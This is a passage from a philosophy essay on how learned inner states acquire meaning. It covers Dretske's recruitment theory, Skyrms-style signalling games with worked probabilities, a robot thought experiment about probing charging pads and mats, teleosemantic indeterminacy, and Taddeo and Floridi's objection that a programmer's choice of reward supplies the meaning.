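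Butlin argues that Dretske's conditions are too weak to define an agent, because AlexNet meets them but pursues no goals. He proposes that an agent must also produce outputs because of what they make possible later, as the boar does when it turns towards the smell. AlexNet can't do this, since its answer to one picture has no effect on which picture comes next.

The AlexNet example matters for the charge of borrowed meaning because it shows that recruitment happens in learners with a teacher as well as in those without one. AlexNet and the bird differ in what their feedback depends on. A red pellet feeds the bird whatever anybody calls it, whereas AlexNet's output counted as correct if it matched a label that somebody had chosen by looking at the picture. If the labellers had regularly mistaken some other animal for a panda, the training would have recruited a state that reflected their mistake.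 So Dretske's account can explain how a learner's states come to mean something without a teacher, but some of the learners it covers did have one.

Dretske's new theory also handles Fodor's objection about the end of the learning period better. Under this theory, a cause that leads to no benefit doesn't help form the state's meaning, however early it occurs. In Rupert's example, horses sometimes trigger a state that cows also trigger, so strictly speaking it indicates only that there is a cow or a horse. But suppose the state makes its owner fetch a milking stool, and this has only ever been useful when the animal was a cow. Then cows explain why the state now controls stool-fetching, and it means *cow*. If a horse triggers the state, that is a mistake even in the first week, so there is no need to specify when learning ended.

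Rupert's version changes the theory slightly to get this result. On this version, the state got its job because cows were there when fetching the stool worked. It can't have got its job *because* it indicated cows, since by Dretske's strict standard it never did. The change seems reasonable, but it makes the state's meaning depend heavily on the record of successes and failures.

### Dretske's sketch and a sea slug

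Dretske wrote as if brains contained inner states like C that cause movements, and Lockery and Stich checked whether they do. There was already good evidence for the separate parts. Neurobiologists had long known of cells whose activity varies with touch or with what the eye sees, and of regions that produce a blink or a scratch when stimulated.

It was harder to explain how the parts become connected, because in 1989 researchers knew very little about the mechanism of operant conditioning, in which food or punishment depends on what the animal does. They knew more about classical conditioning, in which it doesn't. Pavlov's dog, for example, got its meat powder after the bell whether or not it did anything. Lockery and Stich argue that the two are alike in the way that matters to Dretske. In both, many states could gain control of a movement, and the one that does is the one that indicates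 the stimulus paired with the reinforcement.

Their main evidence comes from *Aplysia*, a sea slug. When something touches its siphon, a fleshy spout, the slug pulls its gill into a cavity on its back, and a shock to the tail makes it pull the gill in much more strongly. More than twenty sensory neurons each respond to touch on their own region of the siphon and connect directly to the motor neurons that move the gill. In experiments published in 1983, two groups paired the activity of one sensory neuron with shocks to the tail. Afterwards, activity in that neuron produced a stronger gill response, but activity in an unpaired sensory neuron did not. Later studies located the change at the junction between the sensory neuron and the motor neuron.

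This looks very like recruitment, because several indicators were available and only the one paired with the shock gained control. The owner of the garage ran a new wire, whereas the slug strengthened a connection it already had. Lockery and Stich argue convincingly that this difference doesn't matter, because Dretske needs an explanation of why one indicator gained control and another didn't, and that explanation is the same whether the connection was new or already there.

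The slug experiment is weaker evidence about trial and error, though. The shock came whatever the slug did with its gill, so withdrawing the gill brought no benefit, and the slug had no successful action to discover, as the rat did with the lever. The findings support the part of Dretske's sketch in which learning selects an indicator. They do not bear on the part in which an action's success selects the indicator, though Lockery and Stich mention the hope that more complex kinds of conditioning might use the same mechanisms.

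### Monarchs and viceroys

Lockery and Stich were much less satisfied with the sketch as an account of belief. Their objection uses an example from Dretske. Monarch butterflies store a nasty substance from the milkweed they feed on, and a bird that eats one learns to avoid monarchs. In the example, viceroys look like monarchs but taste fine (which may not be true of real viceroys), and the bird avoids them too. Its state C correlates with monarchs, but also with the larger class of monarchs and viceroys, and with the smaller class of monarchs that taste nasty, since a few monarchs have stored none of the substance. Which of these does C represent?

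In the book, Dretske says that C represents whichever condition explains its control over behaviour. Lockery and Stich apply this to the butterflies and conclude that C must represent only the nasty monarchs, because those are the ones that punished the bird. They then consider a rat whose lever works on some occasions when the lamp is on but not on others. By the same reasoning, the rat's state would represent only the flashes on which the lever works. That seems wrong to them, because the rat learns about the lamp and has no way to tell those flashes from the others. But if C therefore represents everything the bird can't tell apart, it represents both monarchs and viceroys, and the bird is never mistaken about a viceroy. Either way, they think, the theory doesn't give C what we expect of a belief.

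Stich's examples raise the same difficulty as the butterflies. He points out that when the lamp comes on, the rat's state indicates that the city has electricity, that the experimenter has closed the switch, and that pressing the lever will bring food. He also describes a dog called Fido, whose owner fumbles with the lock when he comes home drunk and then beats him. Fido has learned to hide in the basement when he hears the fumbling. Fido's state might be about the noise, the drunkenness or the coming beating, and Stich says he doesn't grasp "function" well enough to decide which.

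Dretske could defend much of his position by insisting on the explanatory test. The city also had power during all the failed presses in the dark, so the presence of power doesn't distinguish the occasions when pressing worked, and it can't be why C acquired its function. Viceroys fail the test too. Suppose a bird has eaten sixteen nasty monarchs, one mild monarch and three viceroys. The viceroys were pleasant to eat, which if anything slowed the learning. The bird learned to avoid such butterflies in spite of the viceroys, so it is hard to see how the state could have acquired the function of indicating viceroys.

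As Lockery and Stich complain, this reasoning counts the mild monarch along with the viceroys, but I suspect Dretske could accept that. A state that means something like *nasty one* is false of the mild monarch, and a rat whose state means *the lever will work now* is wrong on the flashes when the lever doesn't work. Lockery and Stich say that we then can't account for the rat's persistence, but the triggering explanation does account for it. The rat can't tell the flashes apart, so the same state sets off the same movement even when the rat is mistaken.

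The explanatory test can't distinguish between conditions that always occurred together during the learning. In Stich's box, the lamp was on exactly when the second switch was closed, so the history of successful presses doesn't settle which of the two C is for. Stich adds that indication can be vague. If viceroys are common in the east of a region and get steadily rarer towards the west, a bird's inner state indicates monarchs in the far west but only monarchs-or-viceroys in the far east. Somewhere in between, there is no definite answer as to which it indicates.

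Human beliefs make much finer distinctions than that. Oedipus believed that Jocasta would be a good person to marry but didn't believe this of his mother. They were the same woman, so no sequence of successes and failures could have included one without the other. People can also have beliefs about diamonds without being able to tell a diamond from glass. Dretske thought that a person differs from a sea slug mainly in having many more inner states, in a richer network, and he would presumably use that network to explain the extra precision. Oedipus, for example, had other beliefs about his mother, such as where she lived, that he hadn't connected with Jocasta. But this is only an outline of an explanation, and recruitment doesn't supply the details.

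Lockery and Stich are right that conditioning alone is a poor model of what people believe. They think it may still be valuable for understanding animals, because a complete account of a bird's circuits would not tell us why one bird avoids viceroys and another doesn't. We would also need to know what each bird has eaten. Their objection concerns how precise a recruited state's meaning is, but no teacher's intention supplied any of the candidate meanings, whether *lamp on*, *switch closed* or *food for pressing*.

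### A code that nobody agreed on

Dretske assumed that C was correlated with the lamp before the learning started. The philosopher Brian Skyrms studied a simpler case in which even the correlation has to be learned. He used a signalling game, which David Lewis introduced in 1969 to ask how people could come to share a language. One player sees how things are and sends a signal to the other, who sees only the signal and has to act. The players are usually two individuals, but the rules apply equally well to a sensing part and an acting part of one animal, with the signal as an inner state that passes between them.

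Suppose the world is in state A or state B, with equal probability. The sensing part can send signal 1 or signal 2. The acting part can do act *a*, which succeeds in state A, or act *b*, which succeeds in state B. At first, neither signal is connected with either state.

The two parts learn by drawing balls from urns. The sensing part has one urn for each state, and each contains a ball marked 1 and a ball marked 2. The acting part has one urn for each signal, and each contains a ball marked *a* and a ball marked *b*. When the world is in state A, the sensing part draws a ball from its urn for A, sends the signal marked on the ball, and puts it back. The acting part draws a ball from its urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. If the act succeeds, each part adds another ball with the same mark to the urn it used. If the act fails, nothing changes. *Compositional Understanding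 in Signaling Games* (2025) also starts with the options equally weighted, and it traces the rule of choosing in proportion to past reward to the psychologist Richard Herrnstein.

The feedback is purely evaluative. With only two acts, a clever learner could infer from a failure that the other act would have succeeded, but the urns don't implement this inference.

At the start every draw is even, so the agent succeeds half the time. Suppose its first success comes in state A with signal 1. The sensing part's urn for A now has two balls marked 1 and one marked 2, and the acting part's urn for signal 1 has two marked *a* and one marked *b*. The chances of success become

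in state A: 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/2 = 11/18

in state B: 1/2 × 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/2 = 5/12

overall: (11/18 + 5/12) / 2 = 37/72, or about 0.514

The agent has improved in state A but got worse in state B, because there it still sends signal 1 half the time, and signal 1 now tends to produce the wrong act. The overall gain is tiny.

Signal 1 has also begun to carry information. It occurs two times in three in state A and one time in two in state B, so when it occurs, the probability of state A is

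(2/3) / (2/3 + 1/2) = 4/7

The signal raises the probability of state A from 1/2 to 4/7. Skyrms measures the information that a signal carries in favour of a state as the logarithm, to base 2, of the new probability divided by the old one. Here that is log₂(8/7), or about 0.19 bits. A signal that occurred only in state A would raise the probability from 1/2 to 1, and so would carry log₂ 2, or 1 bit. Signal 2 has also changed, although the agent has never succeeded with it. State A now produces it less often, so when it occurs, the probability of state B is 3/5.

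The next success will probably reinforce the same code. Out of every 72 rounds played from this position, we should expect 37 successes. Sixteen of these would pair state A with signal 1 again, and nine would pair state B with signal 2, which fits the same code. The other twelve would go against it. The table assumes that the second success pairs B with 2, and that the first hundred successes consist of fifty pairing A with 1 and fifty pairing B with 2.

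| Stage | Success in A | Success in B | Overall | Probability of A given signal 1 | Bits in favour of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| One success | 11/18 | 5/12 | 37/72 | 4/7 | 0.19 |
| Two successes | 5/9 | 5/9 | 5/9 | 2/3 | 0.42 |
| A hundred successes | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 51/52 | 0.97 |
| Perfect code | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Even after a hundred successes, the urn for state B still contains the ball marked 1 that was there at the start. Dretske's 1981 definition requires the signal to give state A a probability of 1, so by that definition signal 1 carries no information that the world is in state A, and it never will after any finite number of rounds. This is a reason to prefer a measure of information that comes in degrees. The remaining ball also makes error possible, because the agent will occasionally send signal 1 in state B, do act *a*, and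 fail.

### When the code settles and when it sticks

The run in the table was lucky, so it doesn't show what usually happens. Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues proved in *Learning to signal* (2009) that, with probability 1, the proportion of rounds in which the agent succeeds in this game tends to 1. The agent comes to use either signal 1 for A and 2 for B or the reverse, each with probability 1/2. As with words, nothing about signal 1 suits it to state A, and it could just as well have come to mean B. The urns arrive at a code without any agreement, whereas two people who could talk beforehand would agree on one.

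The result is not obvious, because there is another way for things to stay as they are. If the signals are unrelated to the states, the acting part has no reason to pay attention to them, and if it ignores them, the sensing part has no reason to change. Game theorists call this babbling, and the agent begins in exactly this condition. To see why it doesn't stay there, count the balls in the sensing part's urns and work out each pairing's share of the total. Then take

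(share of A with 1) × (share of B with 2) − (share of A with 2) × (share of B with 1)

This quantity is zero when the signals are unrelated to the states. After the first success in the example, it is 2/5 × 1/5 − 1/5 × 1/5, or 1/25. Argiento and colleagues showed that whenever it is above or below zero, learning tends on average to move it further from zero. Chance sets the initial direction, and the rewards then reinforce it. Their theorem concerns the long run and does not give the number of rounds an animal would need.

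With more states, the agent is no longer guaranteed to learn a perfect code. In *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011) allowed any number of states and signals, with one right act for each state. They proved that the expected success rate never falls on average and that it converges to a limit, which may be well short of perfect. Some states can end up with several signals while others have to share one. The agent has some chance of ending up with any code that uses every state and every signal and divides into separate groups, each with only one state or only one signal. One of the faulty codes they describe is 80 per cent as efficient as the best.

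A smaller example, with three states and three signals, shows what goes wrong. Suppose the agent uses signals 1 and 2 for state A, and signal 3 for both B and C. It always succeeds in state A. When it gets signal 3 it has to guess, and it is right in half of those rounds, so it succeeds in two rounds out of three overall. It could reach a perfect code by using signal 2 for state B instead. But on the rare occasions when it sends signal 2 in state B, the acting part almost always does the act for A, because that act has succeeded after signal 2 before. The attempt then fails and leaves the urns unchanged. Hu and colleagues show that, with some probability, all the pairings outside an imperfect code like this one succeed only a finite number of times, however long the game goes on.

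In the two-state game this can't happen. If state A had both signals, state B would have none, and if the states shared one signal, the other signal would have no use. Only the two perfect codes meet the condition.

Signal 3 in the example seems to mean *B or C*. This disjunction, unlike most, is not a problem, because the agent sends the same signal in both states. The example also shows that an act can fail even when the signal is true. If the agent sends signal 3 in state B and does the act for C, it has guessed wrong from a correct signal.

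The model's account of meaning doesn't require the agent to have intentions or any idea of what it is doing. Each part of the agent needs only a memory of what has worked. As Hu and colleagues remark, the players may not even know that they are coordinating with anyone. The explanation also has the form that Dretske wanted. The acting part responds to signal 1 with act *a* because signal 1 went with state A when act *a* succeeded, and the sensing part sends signal 1 in state A for the same reason.

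The model also assumes that something in the agent can tell A from B before learning starts, since the sensing part has a separate urn for each state. The agent therefore learns a signal for a difference it could already detect. Both parts have to receive the reward, which is plausible for two parts of one brain but would need a mechanism. The proofs also assume that the states are equally likely, that the agent's actions don't affect which state comes next, and that the agent forgets nothing.

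The list of states matters too. The two-state game includes nothing that looks like A except A itself, so it cannot settle whether signal 1 means *A* or *A or something that looks like A*. Skyrms's game shows how a signal with no meaning can come to stand for one condition rather than another when the conditions are already specified, but it does not show which conditions an animal's states would pick out in a wood where truffles, other fungi and pleasant smells overlap.

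Finally, the definition of success is set before the first draw and never changes. Act *a* succeeds in state A and act *b* in state B, whoever or whatever set that rule. The signals come to distinguish A from B only because the rule rewards a different act in each state. If act *a* had succeeded in both, the acting part would have learned to do *a* every time, and the rewards would not have favoured signals that distinguished the states.

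## What can acting on the world settle that watching cannot?

In Skyrms's game the learner can tell the two states of the world apart before it has learned anything. Fodor's fox is a harder case, because at dusk it looks just like a dog. A child who only watches the two animals in that light will never see a difference. But if she whistles, the dog comes over and the fox runs off.

Her whistle is a probe action, meaning one whose result gives the learner information that watching would not have given. She might have learned the same thing by watching someone else whistle, but she would have had to wait for that. Perhaps the animals' different reactions can settle the choice between *dog* and *dog or fox*, which the teacher's intention was supposed to settle. A fox has purposes of its own, so an example with lifeless objects is cleaner.

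### Pads and mats

Imagine a battery-powered robot that learns by trial and error. One of its inner states becomes active whenever its camera picks up a flat grey square on the floor. In 70 per cent of cases the square is a charging pad, and driving onto it is worth 1. In the other 30 per cent it is a rubber mat that looks the same and is worth 0. Each approach costs 0.2. A robot that approaches every square earns, on average,

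0.7 × 1 − 0.2 = 0.5

That is better than staying put, so the state comes to control approaching. All of the reward comes from pads, but the size of the reward doesn't show whether the state means *pad* or *pad or mat*. If it means *pad*, it is right 70 per cent of the time, when the robot gains 0.8, and wrong 30 per cent of the time, when the robot loses 0.2. If it means *pad or mat*, it is always right and the robot gains 0.5 on average. The totals are the same:

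0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × (−0.2) = 0.5

Martínez's *Teleosemantics and Indeterminacy* gives a general version of this result. He imagines a creature called Democritus with a brain mechanism that switches on whenever something orange and round is nearby and makes him eat it. Most of these things are peaches, which are good for him. Martínez shows that the mechanism contributes equally to Democritus's fitness whether we describe it as indicating peaches or orange round things. The two descriptions differ in which meals count as successes and which as failures.

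Dretske could correctly reply that only pads explain why the state came to control the robot's approach. But the robot itself treats a mat exactly as it treats a pad, and it finds out which one it has met only after making the trip.

Now give the robot an arm. Screws hold the pads to the floor, but the mats are loose and slide when the robot pushes them. If each push costs *c*, and the robot drives only onto squares that stay put, it earns

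0.7 × (1 − 0.2) − *c* = 0.56 − *c*

This does better than approaching everything if the penalty for a push, *c*, is less than 0.06, which is the penalty for the wasted trips that the push prevents (0.3 × 0.2). If *c* is 0.05, the average is 0.51.

Learning can now recruit two states instead of one. One is active when a square has stayed put, and the other when a square has slid. Driving forward is rewarded after the first and never after the second, so the first comes to control approaching and the second turning away. The robot now has separate states for pads and mats, although nobody told it there were two kinds of square.

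The robot might take a long time to learn to push squares and use the result. If it pushes each square and then drives onto it regardless, it earns only 0.45, so pushing doesn't help until the robot has learned to use what it finds. Even then the gain is 0.01 per square, which is small compared with the difference between a good trip and a wasted one. If the robot only compared its average earnings with and without pushing, it would need nearly 14,000 squares with pushing and as many without before the expected difference was twice the standard error, a common rule of thumb for telling a real difference from luck.

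### What would have corrected the robot

Mats slide when pushed and pads don't, whatever anyone thinks about them. Even before the robot first pushes anything, it is true that a push would have shown that the object in front of it was a mat. The mat would slide the same way whether the person who put it there wanted to keep the floor dry, wanted to fool the robot, or mistook it for a pad. So if the robot's state means *pad* because of what would have corrected it, that meaning doesn't depend on anyone's intentions.

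Cameron Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, also bases content on a learner's ability to detect its own errors. He sets aside networks that learn from labelled examples, because a programmer who supplies the right answers is doing the work that a theory of content has to explain. He quotes Fodor on frogs, which snap at both flies and BB pellets. Fodor thought the important thing was that frogs would go on snapping at pellets for ever, not that they sometimes do it, whereas a person who swats at a speck can discover the mistake and recover. The robot with an arm can also discover its mistakes and recover from them.

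However, what would have corrected the robot depends on which probes it would make. If each push carried a penalty of 0.07, pushing would bring the average down to 0.49, and the robot would have no reason to do it. If only 10 per cent of the squares were mats, the penalty would have to be less than 0.02 for the robot to have a reason to push. It would be odd if the same state meant *pad* in one building and *pad or mat* in another because the second had fewer mats. Similar calculations may apply to evolution. *Misrepresentation is not a Problem for Correlational Theories of Meaning* (Sober, Shapiro and Roche, 2018) identifies circumstances in which natural selection leads organisms to a belief with the content *X* rather than *X or Y*.

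Slater raised a related problem about Dretske's doorbell. She argued that if animals sometimes press it, its reliability as a sign of a visitor depends on how much the householder wants visitors and whether she has a better way to check, such as looking through the curtains. The robot's costs are physical facts, so they don't make its meaning borrowed, but they also seem to have little to do with what its state is about.

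If a defender counts every probe the robot could make, including those it never would, some of them might reveal which factory made a pad. But nobody thinks the state is mistaken about pads from the wrong factory. The defender would therefore have to count only differences that affect the reward, which gives the reward a large part in determining what the state means.

Nor does probing give learning a clear end. Suppose that a tenth of the mats are glued down, so that the push doesn't expose them. Out of every hundred squares, the robot now drives onto 70 pads and three mats, and it earns

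0.7 × 0.8 − 0.03 × 0.2 − 0.05 = 0.504

Pushing is still worthwhile. A second probe, used only on squares that stayed put, would be worthwhile only if its penalty were less than about 0.008. If no such probe is available, the robot will stop after pushing, and both pads and glued mats will activate the same state. We can ask whether this state means *pad* or *pad or glued mat*, just as Fodor asked about dogs and foxes.

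It is also unclear whether learning to push corrects the robot's original state. That state still responds to every grey square, and it now makes the robot push the square instead of driving onto it. The robot has gained a new state that responds to pads, but the old one may have meant *grey square* all along. Similarly, a child who learns that some dogs on her street bite, and stops patting them, has not discovered that they aren't dogs. To show that the robot's original state was mistaken about mats, we would need something more, such as a change in that state so that it stopped responding to them.

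### What unlimited probing would leave open

Even if the robot could probe without limit or penalty, its new state, which is active when a grey square has stayed put, could still mean *pad*, *source of charge*, *whatever produces reward*, or just a certain pattern on its sensors. If every pad works and nothing else charges the robot, no probe can separate *pad* from *source of charge*, because both apply to exactly the same things.

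Unusual cases can separate them. Suppose the robot's reward is a rise in its battery gauge reading. The robot encounters four things that all look like pads and seem to stay put when pushed. Whether the state is right about them depends on what the state means.

| What the robot encounters | *Pad* | *Source of charge* | *Produces reward* | *Sensor pattern* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pad with no power | right | wrong | wrong | right |
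| A plate from another machine that happens to charge the robot | wrong | right | right | right |
| A magnetic dummy that only makes the gauge rise | wrong | wrong | right | right |
| A false signal in the camera and the arm | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |

With better probes, such as a voltage test, the robot would learn to ignore the dead pad and the false signal, but to drive onto the plate and the dummy. Its behaviour would then match the *produces reward* column. That wouldn't show what the state meant before this learning, because a robot that avoids dead pads may just have learned that some pads are dead.

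How the designer defined the reward also matters. The IDEAL Course's *Interactional motivation in agents and robots* contrasts two ways to build an agent that seeks food. In the first, the designer rewards states of the world in which the agent reaches food, so she has to decide what counts as food. In the second, she attaches a value to an interaction, such as biting something and tasting good food, and the agent has to discover which things are edible. If the robot's designer had rewarded it for being on a pad, a dead pad would have brought the same reward as a live one, and probing would not have taught the robot to avoid it.

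The sensor pattern is the hardest candidate to rule out, because the result of every probe reaches the robot through its sensors. When the robot learns to push, *looks like a grey square* becomes *looks like a grey square and resists the arm*, and a voltage test adds another sensor reading to the pattern. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a similar difficulty for Fodor's later theory. Dogs affect the brain only through particular sights and sounds. If just one pattern on the eye connected dogs with the brain state they cause, Fodor's conditions would make the state mean that pattern. If there are many patterns, all the connections don't depend on a single one, and the conditions may give the state no meaning at all.

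But some learners can add new signs to the list, and something must then unify the signs on it. Buckner's example is an experiment with ravens that he published with Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber in 2016. Ravens behave differently when a rival is watching them hide food. Sceptics had argued that ravens in earlier experiments were responding only to where the rival's eyes were pointing. In the new experiment, ravens first learned to spy through a peephole on a person hiding food, so that they could steal it. Later they hid their own food beside a covered window with an open peephole, while a loudspeaker played another raven's sounds. They could see no rival, but they behaved as they did when a rival was watching through the open window, and not as they did when the window was covered and nobody could see in.

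Buckner concludes that ravens represent *seeing* and not just the direction of a gaze, since there was no gaze to respond to, though he acknowledges that some sceptics remain unconvinced. If he is right, a state can be about something in the world even though the animal can detect it only by its signs. A similar argument would apply to a robot that kept finding new signs of pads for itself. This is a reason to reject the sensor pattern as what the robot's state is about, but it doesn't help us choose between *pad*, *source of charge* and *whatever produces reward*.

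### Choosing by what brings success

One way to choose is to extend Dretske's test and say that the state means whatever explains its success. The Stanford Encyclopedia illustrates this with rabbits that have inherited neurons that respond to dogs, and to things that merely look like dogs, by making the rabbit freeze. Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander pointed out that only the dogs eat rabbits, so dogs explain why the neurons were useful. Nicholas Agar replied that the correct explanation would then mention *predators* with certain features rather than dogs. Similarly, pads explain the robot's success better than grey squares do, but pads help only because they supply charge.

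*Should the teleosemanticist be afraid of semantic indeterminacy?* (Bergman 2021) describes the general pattern, which Bergman takes from Neander. A frog tracks small dark moving things in order to track flies, and it tracks flies in order to track food. All three help explain why its ancestors survived. If we take the frog's state to mean the item nearest the senses, it is true as often as possible, whereas if we take it to mean the item nearest the benefit, it is worth as much as possible when true. Before the robot learned to push, for example, *grey square* was true every time but worth only 0.5 on average, whereas *pad* was true 70 per cent of the time and worth 0.8 when true. Asking what explains success doesn't tell us whether being true more often matters more than being worth more when true.

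In Millikan's own theory, a state's meaning depends on the system that uses it. The mechanism that shoots out the frog's tongue doesn't need information about what the prey looks like, only about whether conditions are right for shooting out the tongue to bring the usual benefit. The part of the robot that drives it forward needs information about whether charge is available, so the theory seems to favour *source of charge*.

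But success depends on many conditions. Neander's example is a male hoverfly chasing a female. His ancestors reproduced only when the female was fertile and lived long enough to lay eggs, so on Millikan's theory he seems to be mistaken if he chases an infertile female, or one that a bat is about to eat. Likewise, the robot's state would be false if somebody was going to unplug the pad before the robot arrived. David Papineau tried to limit the conditions to those needed for the job that the user does by itself. In the frog's case, he takes that job to be catching flying insects. Bergman asks why the job is not catching *non-poisonous* flying insects, since no other part of the frog checks for poison.

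It is also odd for content to go so far beyond what a creature can respond to. Paul Pietroski imagined creatures called kimu, which climb a hill to look at red sunsets and so happen to avoid their predators. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them up the hill means that there are no predators there, although only the colour red triggers it.

When a frog snaps at a pellet, nothing in it has malfunctioned, so Neander thinks it strange to say that the frog has made an error. She therefore prefers contents that are close to what the senses pick up. Her critics reply that if we move contents towards the senses, we will have trouble stopping before the pattern of light on the retina. Her argument from malfunction also applies less clearly to the robot, because she allows that people, who build up their abilities by learning and inference, can make mistakes without malfunctioning.

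Martínez tries to avoid choosing a single item by constructing the content from the candidates, as a cluster of properties that occur together because something keeps them together. Peaches, for example, are round, orange and nutritious, and these properties occur together for a reason. There is also a common reason why pads are grey, fixed and electrically live, but it includes the plans of the people who make them. Those plans help explain why there are pads for the robot to learn about, but whether they also help make the robot's state mean *pad* is a separate question.

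### Choosing by where learning is heading

Buckner proposes a "forward-looking" theory, on which a state's content is whatever property error-correcting learning is likely to make the state indicate better in its environment, if learning changes it at all. He thinks that Dretske went wrong by looking for content in the past. If a state must have correlated strictly with its content during learning, it could not have been mistaken then, but if a looser correlation is enough, too many properties could be its content.

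Buckner's main example is a network that predicts its next input, compares the prediction with what arrives, and changes its connections to reduce the error. It learns to distinguish patterns that predict different things and, because it has fewer inner units than inputs, to merge patterns that predict the same things. He cites William James, who doubted that we would distinguish cold from wet if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold. A network that only watched grey squares, some of them pads and some mats, would merge the two for the same reason. But if it pushes a square that it predicts will resist, and the square slides, the error is a reason to separate them.

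On this theory, a state's content depends on what it will come to indicate. Buckner answers the objection that this is circular by arguing that the learner can detect an error now without knowing where its learning is heading. If it takes a plastic decoy for a duck, it expects quacking and feathers, and it changes its connections when they don't appear. He denies that every change counts as a correction, since bad changes lead to more failed predictions and tend not to last. The learner also never has to finish learning, which is a better answer to Fodor's question about when learning ends than any date would be. Its state only has to be close enough to a stable pattern in the world that further changes will probably bring it closer.

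But the learner can't expect quacking unless it already has states that represent quacking. Buckner accepts this and says that simpler states get their content from evolution or basic conditioning. His theory therefore can't explain how the first states got their content.

Which way learning will go may also not be settled. When Buckner's three-year-old daughter saw a tiger at the zoo, she called it a big kitty. He says her state already meant *cat*, because she would predictably learn to exclude tigers. A reviewer asked why it might not come to mean *tiger* instead. Buckner replied that the answer depends on which change is in fact overwhelmingly more likely, and allowed that a state might split in two. If the robot's state split into one for pads and one for mats, the theory would need a further reason to say that the original state had meant *pad*.

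The daughter's likely future also includes adults who will tell her that the animal is a tiger. A forward-looking theory would therefore make teachers part of what fixes the content of her thought, but through what they would do, not what they silently intend. The robot's future includes only the floor, but the particular floor still matters. If somebody moved the robot to a building without mats, it would have no reason to learn the difference. And if it could never learn to detect glued mats, Buckner would not say that its state excluded them. He defends this limit because he wants experiments to settle what an animal represents, by showing it evidence of its mistakes and seeing whether it changes.

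Bergman would accept that some simple states have no single content. Philosophers can't even agree on which answer a good theory should give about the frog, and he thinks the best explanation is that no single answer is right. He distinguishes this from a more serious problem, raised by Saul Kripke, in which past use of a word places no limit on what would count as using it correctly in future. The candidates for the frog's state form a short and orderly list, so its content is more like the meaning of "bald", which has unclear cases but is still useful. Martínez, by contrast, assumes that many mental states have exactly one content and that a good theory should find it. If Bergman is right about the robot, an engineer could still write "pad detector" beside the state in her notes. That would settle what her label meant, but it wouldn't change how the robot pushes squares and drives onto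 them.

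## Does whoever sets the reward supply the meaning?

The engineer who wrote "pad detector" in her notes also decided that a rise in the battery gauge would count as reward. The robot learned about grey squares only because some of them raised that number. Her choice of reward might therefore give the robot's states their content, even if her label doesn't.

Taddeo and Floridi raised this objection in their review of attempts to give machines meanings of their own. The objection depends on a strict view of what such an attempt may assume.

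### Learning Chinese from a Chinese dictionary

Stevan Harnad gave the symbol grounding problem its classic form in 1990. Someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a dictionary written only in Chinese could look up a word, then the words in its definition, and go on for years without finding out that one of them meant *horse*. A computer that handles symbols only by their shapes seems to be in the same position. Harnad asked how its symbols could have a meaning that wasn't "parasitic on the meanings in our heads".

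In Searle's story of the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows written instructions for answering Chinese messages. His answers are good, but he doesn't understand them. Müller (2015), in *Which symbol grounding problem should we try to solve?*, points out that the man and the instructions together might still understand Chinese. He thinks the story leaves us with the task of explaining how a system could understand something that its central symbol-handler does not. Giving the man a camera and a microphone doesn't obviously help, because Searle can reply that their signals reach the man as more Chinese he can't understand.

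Harnad himself proposed connecting symbols to the senses. For example, a neural network would find the features that views of horses have in common, and the system would attach a name to those features. Taddeo and Floridi objected that such a network either learns from examples somebody has sorted or finds groups itself using biases somebody has built in.

They test every proposal against what they call the zero semantical commitment condition, which has three parts:

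- The agent may not start with any meaning built in.
- Nobody who already understands may load meaning into it from outside.
- The agent may have resources of its own, such as sensors, memory and learning algorithms, provided that these are not already semantic.

The first two parts apply Dretske's rule about recipes to machines. But the condition's strictness depends on what counts as a semantic resource, and Taddeo and Floridi interpret the term broadly. One robot in their review measured its distance from an object at regular intervals and plotted distance against time. Different encounters, such as chases and escapes, produced curves of different shapes. The robot grouped similar curves without anyone labelling the groups, then used them to predict how a new encounter would turn out. Taddeo and Floridi still held that the robot failed the condition because the programmer had supplied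 the coordinate system.

That seems too strict. A coordinate system arranges pairs of numbers, much as a retina's layout arranges spots of light, and neither is about chases. They also object that when a network groups things for itself, a supervisor has to check afterwards whether the groups make sense. But a biologist who checks which cells in a frog's brain respond to flies doesn't give those cells their content.

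### CLARION and its rewards

Their objection to rewards is more serious. They direct it at CLARION, a system that Ron Sun and Todd Peterson described in 1998. Sun thought that an agent's representations stand for the uses it can make of things, and that the agent acquires these representations by dealing with those things. CLARION first learns by trial and error, without explicit rules. Three layers of a neural network calculate the values of possible actions. A fourth layer compares them, chooses an action and forms an explicit rule, which it adds to a store of symbols.

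The trial-and-error stage uses Q-learning, the method by which the boar came to value turning towards a faint smell. In full, its rule for revising an estimate is

*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + *α* [*R* + *γ* max *Q*(*s*′, *a*′) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

*R* is again the reward that has just arrived, and max picks out the estimate for the best next action. The learning rate *α*, a number between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error in the bracket that the learner corrects in each update.

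For example, a robot starts in the first of three cells in a corridor and gets a reward of 1 when it reaches the third, which ends the trip. All its estimates start at 0, *α* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9. On the first trip, only the last move brings a reward, so only the estimate for that move changes, from 0 to 0.5. On the second trip, the move out of the first cell leads to the cell where that last move begins, so the estimate for the first move becomes 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.225.

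| | Moving right from the first cell | Moving right from the second cell |
|---|---|---|
| After one trip | 0 | 0.5 |
| After two trips | 0.225 | 0.75 |
| After three trips | 0.45 | 0.875 |
| In the long run | 0.9 | 1 |

Although nobody tells the robot which way to go, Taddeo and Floridi point out that the programmer sets the task, the goal, the criteria for success and failure, and the rewards and punishments. Her idea of success appears in the formula as *R*. Taddeo and Floridi conclude that she has supplied from outside what lets CLARION give its symbols a meaning.

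Sun held that an agent is directed at things in the world through its dealings with them before it represents anything, and that this directedness might evolve. Taddeo and Floridi reply that he assumes this directedness without explaining how it arises. They also extend their objection to artificial evolution, in which a program scores a population of agents, copies the best with variations, and repeats the process. The programmer chooses the first agents and their environment, and writes the fitness formula that scores them. Taddeo and Floridi say that even if she ended up with agents of the kind Sun wanted, she would have imposed their directedness on them by choosing the right formula.

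### From choosing a reward to fixing a content

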